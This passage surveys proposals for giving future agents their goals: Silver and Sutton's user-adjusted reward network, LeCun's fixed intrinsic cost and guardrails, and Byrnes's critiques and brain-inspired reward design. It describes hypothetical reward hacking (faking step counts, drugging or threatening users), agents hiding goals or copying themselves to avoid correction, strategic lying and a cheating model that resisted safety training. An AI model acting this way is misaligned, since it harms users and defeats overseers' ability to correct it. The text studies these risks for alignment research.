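The first steps of Turner's argument suggest an explanation. If a model cheats while treating cheating as forbidden, training may strengthen a general readiness to break rules as well as the cheating itself, whereas if it cheats with permission, training may strengthen only the habit of using allowed shortcuts. Another reading is that the model imitates the sort of character who would cheat, without acquiring a goal, and has learned the rest of that character's conduct from human writing. Both readings fit the effect of the instructions, and on both, the result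 depends on what the model had learned before it was trained on the reward.

After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the cheating model standard safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave on tasks where it acted as an agent.

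## Three proposals for giving future agents their goals

A game comes with a score and a coding task comes with tests, but an agent that worked for someone for many years, on whatever that person asked for, would need rewards for tasks its designers never thought of. Three proposals for such an agent differ in which parts are hand-coded and which are learned.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a learned reward function that users keep correcting. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposes a cost function with one part that people write and training never changes, and another part that is learned. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that both plans leave the main problem unsolved. He makes this argument most fully in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).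 He hopes to learn from the human brain, whose inborn drives he regards as a working example of a reward function.

| | Silver and Sutton | LeCun | Byrnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people write | The training method and the channel for feedback | The intrinsic cost and the guardrails | A reward function modelled on inborn drives |
| What the system learns | Reward function, world model, policy | World model, critic, policy | World model, desires, and detectors that feed the reward |
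| What should keep the learned part on course | Users' feedback | The fixed cost, which trains the critic | Rewards for thoughts, and pauses in learning |
| What researchers have built | No version of the full scheme | World models, and planners that reach a given goal | No version for an AI system |

### Rewards that users adjust

Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, object to rewards based on people's expectations. A rater who reads a cake recipe can only guess how good the cake will be, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. An agent trained on such guesses can't discover a recipe that raters underestimate.

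Silver and Sutton call rewards that measure consequences "grounded". Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system.

Few goals can be checked automatically the way a proof can, but the world offers many measurements, such as heart rates, exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels. An agent that maximized just one of them would make a poor general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

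Training would then work on two levels. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward from the network, and the system adjusts the network so that the resulting policy satisfies the user:

choose w to maximize U(π_w), where π_w is the best policy for the reward R_w.

Here w stands for the network's settings and U for the user's satisfaction. Singh and colleagues searched for reward functions in the same way, with a fitness score in place of the user.

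In a version of the fitness example with invented numbers and only two measurements, the reward starts at 1 point per thousand steps and 1 point per hour of sleep.

| Plan | Steps per day (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Reward at 1 point per hour of sleep | Reward at 4 points per hour of sleep | User's satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly rest | 4 | 8 | 12 | 36 | 5 |
| Walks at lunchtime | 9 | 7.5 | 16.5 | **39** | 8 |
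| Long runs late at night | 14 | 6 | **20** | 38 | 3 |

The agent first recommends the late runs. The user reports being exhausted, and the system raises the weight on sleep to 4. The agent, still maximizing its reward, now recommends the walks. The user has given only a couple of ratings, while the fitness tracker has supplied data day and night. This is how Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a lot of independent learning.

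Silver and Sutton accept that such agents would bring new risks. An agent that acts alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its hardware fails or a pandemic changes society, and it could notice that its behaviour is distressing people and stop. A mistake in the reward function could also be corrected. If a paperclip-making agent started to worry people, its reward function could change long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other, and say that neither process guarantees perfect alignment. They also think that the slowness of real experiments, such as drug trials, may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

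The chapter describes the reward network in a few paragraphs and reports no experiment with it.

### Ways to earn the reward without the result

Byrnes replies that an agent could earn these rewards by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drugging the user to increase sleep, or forcing the user to exercise under threat of death. An agent with five years to improve someone's score on a Spanish exam could gather money and computers around the world in case they became useful, or bribe whoever runs the exam.

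Adjusting the weights doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the paint shaker registers 100,000 steps a day while the user sleeps for eight hours. This plan beats the lunchtime walks on both measurements, so it earns more reward under any positive weights. Byrnes compares a large space of such reward functions to a snake pit, because a sophisticated method for choosing among them is no use if every option is dangerous.

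He pictures the reward as a weighted combination of about 100 measurements, though he acknowledges that he is guessing at the details. Silver and Sutton's network could be more complex, and might learn from the user's complaints to ignore a step counter that isn't on a wrist. But the complaints are also a measurement, and the agent could raise its score by threatening the user into giving good ratings.

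Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would adapt as soon as its paperclips caused distress. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes responds that someone still has to write code that defines well-being or distress, and that an agent could satisfy the code by changing the signals people give. Byrnes's examples assume an agent with far more power over its user than a fitness app has, but Silver and Sutton expect their approach to lead to superhuman agents.

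### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

LeCun, who was at Meta when he wrote his paper, wants to prevent the agent's basic drives from drifting. He gives the agent an intrinsic cost, a hard-wired measure of its discomfort that neither training nor outsiders may change. The agent tries to keep this cost low over the long run. It also has a critic, which is a learned value function that predicts future intrinsic cost. The total cost of a state s is

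C(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s) + Σ v_j TC_j(s).

Each IC_i is a hard-wired drive, each TC_j is a trainable part of the critic, and u_i and v_j are weights. A robot's drives might register a low battery, dangerous heat or too much force on its limbs. LeCun also suggests social drives that make human company pleasant and human pain unpleasant. He prefers drives to programmed behaviours because an agent with an objective can find another way to meet it when conditions change.

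The agent stores the states it passes through, along with their intrinsic costs. To train the critic, it retrieves a state s_τ and the intrinsic cost δ steps later, then adjusts the critic to reduce

‖IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ)‖².

If half of a robot's trips to a distant room ended with a flat battery, and a flat battery costs 10, the critic will learn to predict a cost of 5 for setting out. The fixed cost corrects the learned one, as long as the memory holds suitable examples. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that LeCun's design has no rules for what this memory should keep or let fade.

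The agent plans much as PETS does, by looking for actions whose predicted results have a low total cost. The intrinsic cost applies directly to the predicted states, so the code people write influences planning more directly than it does in MuZero.

A fixed formula still needs a stable input. The robot can read its battery level from a dedicated sensor, but it has to use its learned representation of the world to tell that a person is in pain, and later training could change that representation.

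A module called the configurator sets the weights to suit the current task. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a cost of 5 for bumping into someone and 1 for delay, or a slow route, with a cost of 4 for delay. At equal weights, the fast route costs 6 and the slow one 4, so the robot takes the slow route. If the configurator halves the weight on bumping into people, the fast route costs 3.5 and the robot takes it instead. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to build and train the configurator as an open question.

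### Guardrails on planning

LeCun has since put more emphasis on guardrails. According to Crest Africa, he said designers should hard-wire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as essential, along with simpler rules such as not running people over, and compared them all to animal instincts. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted this safety by design with the fine-tuning that developers use to make language models safer.

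One way to write a guardrail is as a limit on the planner:

minimize the task's cost, subject to g_k(s_t) ≤ 0 for every guardrail k and every predicted state s_t.

A limit is stricter than a penalty. In the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited, progress could offset the penalty for a crash. A planner with this limit would reject any plan in which it predicted a crash, however fast the route.

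However, the planner can only check its predictions. Suppose 100 fast routes would each hit someone, and for each route the model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly predicting that the way is clear. The chance that at least one passes the check is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one does, the planner will choose it over a slower route that is actually safe.

According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. In an earlier essay on LeCun's paper, Byrnes agreed that the architecture might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone worked out what to put in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes's objection to Silver's happiness signals also applies to LeCun's suggestion that an agent should feel good when it perceives joy in nearby people, since the agent could force people to show signs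 of joy.

Researchers have built the world models and planners but have tested little of the rest. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) lists several such systems, including DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2, whose planners measure the distance to a goal in learned features. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues trained features so that this distance approximates how hard the goal is to reach. A place just behind a wall should then count as far away, even if it looks close. LeCun co-wrote the paper, which reports much better planning on simple control tasks.

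*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) adds a separate critic that learns to give a plan a lower cost when it continues with useful steps than when it continues with irrelevant ones. Neither system's critic learns from a record of the agent's own discomfort, so these results don't show whether a fixed set of drives would keep a critic's judgments from going wrong.

### Correcting an agent that expects correction

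Silver and Sutton rely on users to correct the reward. Engineers now usually respond to a failure by changing the reward or the training environment and training again, which Byrnes calls the usual debugging loop. He expects this to keep working for a while and to produce impressive, profitable agents. He argues that it will fail when agents become good enough at planning:

1. Training gives an agent a goal that its programmers didn't want.
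2. The agent understands that programmers shut down or alter agents when they discover such goals.
3. An altered agent would no longer pursue the goal, so plans that lead to alteration score badly.
4. Plans that prevent it score better, for example by hiding the goal or copying the agent to another computer.

Byrnes compares this to packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. The agent doesn't need any special hostility to its programmers to treat them as one more thing that could go wrong. The paperclip agent made the same choice when it blocked its designers' update.

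A less capable agent might try to hide its goal and get caught, which would warn people in time. Byrnes expects developers to train that behaviour away and conclude they have solved the problem. In a partly similar case, safety training corrected Anthropic's cheating model only in chat-style tests, though that result doesn't show that the model anticipated correction.

The argument's first step is the most open to dispute. Silver and Sutton expect many small corrections, which might give an agent an acceptable goal before it can resist them. Byrnes answers that an agent judges a new plan by its learned value function, and the reward can correct that function only after the agent has acted, which would be too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward. His argument is also relevant to LeCun's comparison with flying, because aircraft don't plan ways to evade inspection.

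Byrnes considers some possible solutions. People could try to stop hostile agents from acting on their goals, but they would be competing against ever more capable opponents. People could also reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would give the agent less reason to seize control, but it would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. A DeepMind group working on a technique called MONA sees effective strategies that people don't understand as dangerous, while Silver and Sutton present them as an advantage.

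He also argues that agents trained this way would be callous by default. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already want ice cream or want to fit in with other people. Most people want to fit in, and language models inherit much of their behaviour from human writing. An agent that learns mainly from its own experience would have neither source of decent behaviour unless its reward function supplied one.

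### Human drives as a reward function

Byrnes therefore studies how the brain does it. He describes the brain as a reinforcement learning system with an inborn reward function, in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and other people's feelings matter. The brain learns its model of the world during life, so the genome can't refer directly to a learned concept such as "my friend is unhappy", just as designers can't easily write a utility function over concepts an agent hasn't learned yet.

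In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes suggests how the brain might get around this:

1. Hard-wired detectors respond to faces, voices and human touch.
2. While they respond, a separate predictor learns which activity in the world model goes with the presence of a person.
3. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but keeps running.
4. If someone then thinks about an absent friend in pain, the predictor responds to the thought, and the reward function produces real displeasure.

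Byrnes's version resembles Hibbard's plan to specify John Smith by his photographs and match the specification to a learned model. The hard-wired detectors label the examples from which the predictor learns the match. An engineer who copied the design would write the detectors, the rule for when the predictor learns, and the reward for its output.

Byrnes explains the third step with the example of a spider. An inborn detector can make the sight of a big spider unpleasant, but it can't detect a spider that is out of view. If learning relied on that detector alone, a person could end the displeasure by closing their eyes, and would learn that an unseen spider is fine. A predictor that also responds to the thought of the spider sustains the displeasure, so the person continues to avoid the spider.

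### Rewards that read thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. He thinks almost every reward function in published research is of this type, with curiosity rewards among the few exceptions. His main objection is that such a function can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught.

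Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each lie and loses 10 points if it is caught. Lying then raises its expected score whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. If the designers raise the penalty to 100 points, that threshold falls to 1%. Heavier penalties discourage more lies, but they also reward the agent for judging which lies will go unnoticed. Byrnes expects an agent trained like this to learn that breaking rules is good when nobody can tell, and eventually to do something catastrophic because of it.

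A reward that depended on thoughts could make the idea of lying unpleasant whether or not anyone would find out. Byrnes gives the example of an imaginary being that offers him small favours for his family in exchange for killing billions of aliens he will never meet. He would refuse, even though no one would ever know, because thinking about the victims triggers his compassion. An agent with a behaviourist reward function would not find the thought of the victims unpleasant in this way.

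He describes pride in similar terms. People get a little reward from imagining how their friends would see them, so they may follow a norm because doing so feels good now. Such a desire doesn't depend only on how things turn out. In an earlier proposal, Byrnes imagined a paperclip agent that scores each plan on whether there will be many paperclips and whether humans will remain in control throughout. An agent that cared only about the final outcome could take control from people and give it back at the end.

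### Too much shaping or too little

Even with a well-chosen reward, designers must decide how closely the agent's desires should come to match it. If the corridor robot's training stops early, the robot may keep heading for the lamp. If training continues after a coin has jammed the dock's contact, the robot may learn to want the jam. Byrnes calls the first problem under-sculpting and the second over-sculpting.

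An over-sculpted agent exploits errors in its reward function. If human feedback is part of the reward, it might kidnap people's families to get good ratings. Pausing updates to its desires would prevent some of this, but the agent would then keep whatever desires its early experience happened to give it. Those desires would also have to generalize to new situations, with no reward to correct them.

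People sometimes benefit from under-sculpting. Many avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, although their inborn reward function would favour the drug once they took it. Some addicts take medicine that blocks the drug's reward. But designers might worry if an agent resisted or changed its reward function in the same way.

Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates after a fixed time would be too crude, and that the brain may instead pause them selectively. If the predictor for people learns only when someone is present, most people won't gradually learn that it is fine to betray an absent friend. Byrnes presents this account as partial and simplified, and says he has no general solution to the dilemma.

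### Objections to Byrnes

In a talk, Sutton asked whether people fear future AI because of the systems themselves, which don't exist yet, or because they distrust anything unfamiliar. Byrnes replies that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* also discusses agents that don't exist yet, and that its reasoning about their goals deserves the same scrutiny as the rest of the paper.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that companies may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, which would also give them tools for alignment. Byrnes agreed that companies would probably fix the flagrant lying and cheating of models such as OpenAI's o3, but through the usual debugging loop. By his argument, such fixes provide little evidence about agents that can plan around them.

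One objection to Byrnes's own proposal is that a thought detector is another proxy. A person can avoid thinking about someone they have harmed, and an agent might learn patterns of thought that its detector misses. Human drives are also a mixed precedent, since people with normal compassion have fought wars and kept slaves. Byrnes says that nobody knows how the relevant part of the brain's reward function works, and that he has no good plan for a safe reward function.

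Some readers think designers could avoid the problem of specifying good goals. One commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposed making agents averse to risk, with a utility for resources w of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

This utility never exceeds 1, however much the agent gains. A rebellion that succeeds with probability p and otherwise gains nothing is therefore worth at most p. A guaranteed payment of w is worth more if w exceeds −ln(1 − p)/α. With α at 1 per dollar, a payment of $2.31 would beat a 90% chance of gaining everything. The designers wouldn't need to know what the agent wanted the money for, but the agent would have to trust them to pay, and training would have to give it this attitude to risk. The commenter thinks that would be easy but accepts that some questions need testing first.

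Another commenter proposes that the agent treat reward as uncertain evidence of what is valuable. Such an agent should hesitate before doing anything irreversible, because it might later find that it was wrong. Byrnes replies that a reward function is whatever fills a particular slot in the learning algorithm, and that how the trained agent regards it depends on the algorithm. The designers would still have to find a training process that produces an agent that treats reward this way.

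A third proposal was to search for good reward functions in simulations where many agents interact. Byrnes agrees that the strengths of different drives may need tuning by experiment, since people suffer when their own drives are far too strong or too weak. But he wants to use theory first to identify a set of reward functions that includes at least some good ones. He also warns that a simulation might select agents that care about one another but are indifferent to humans.
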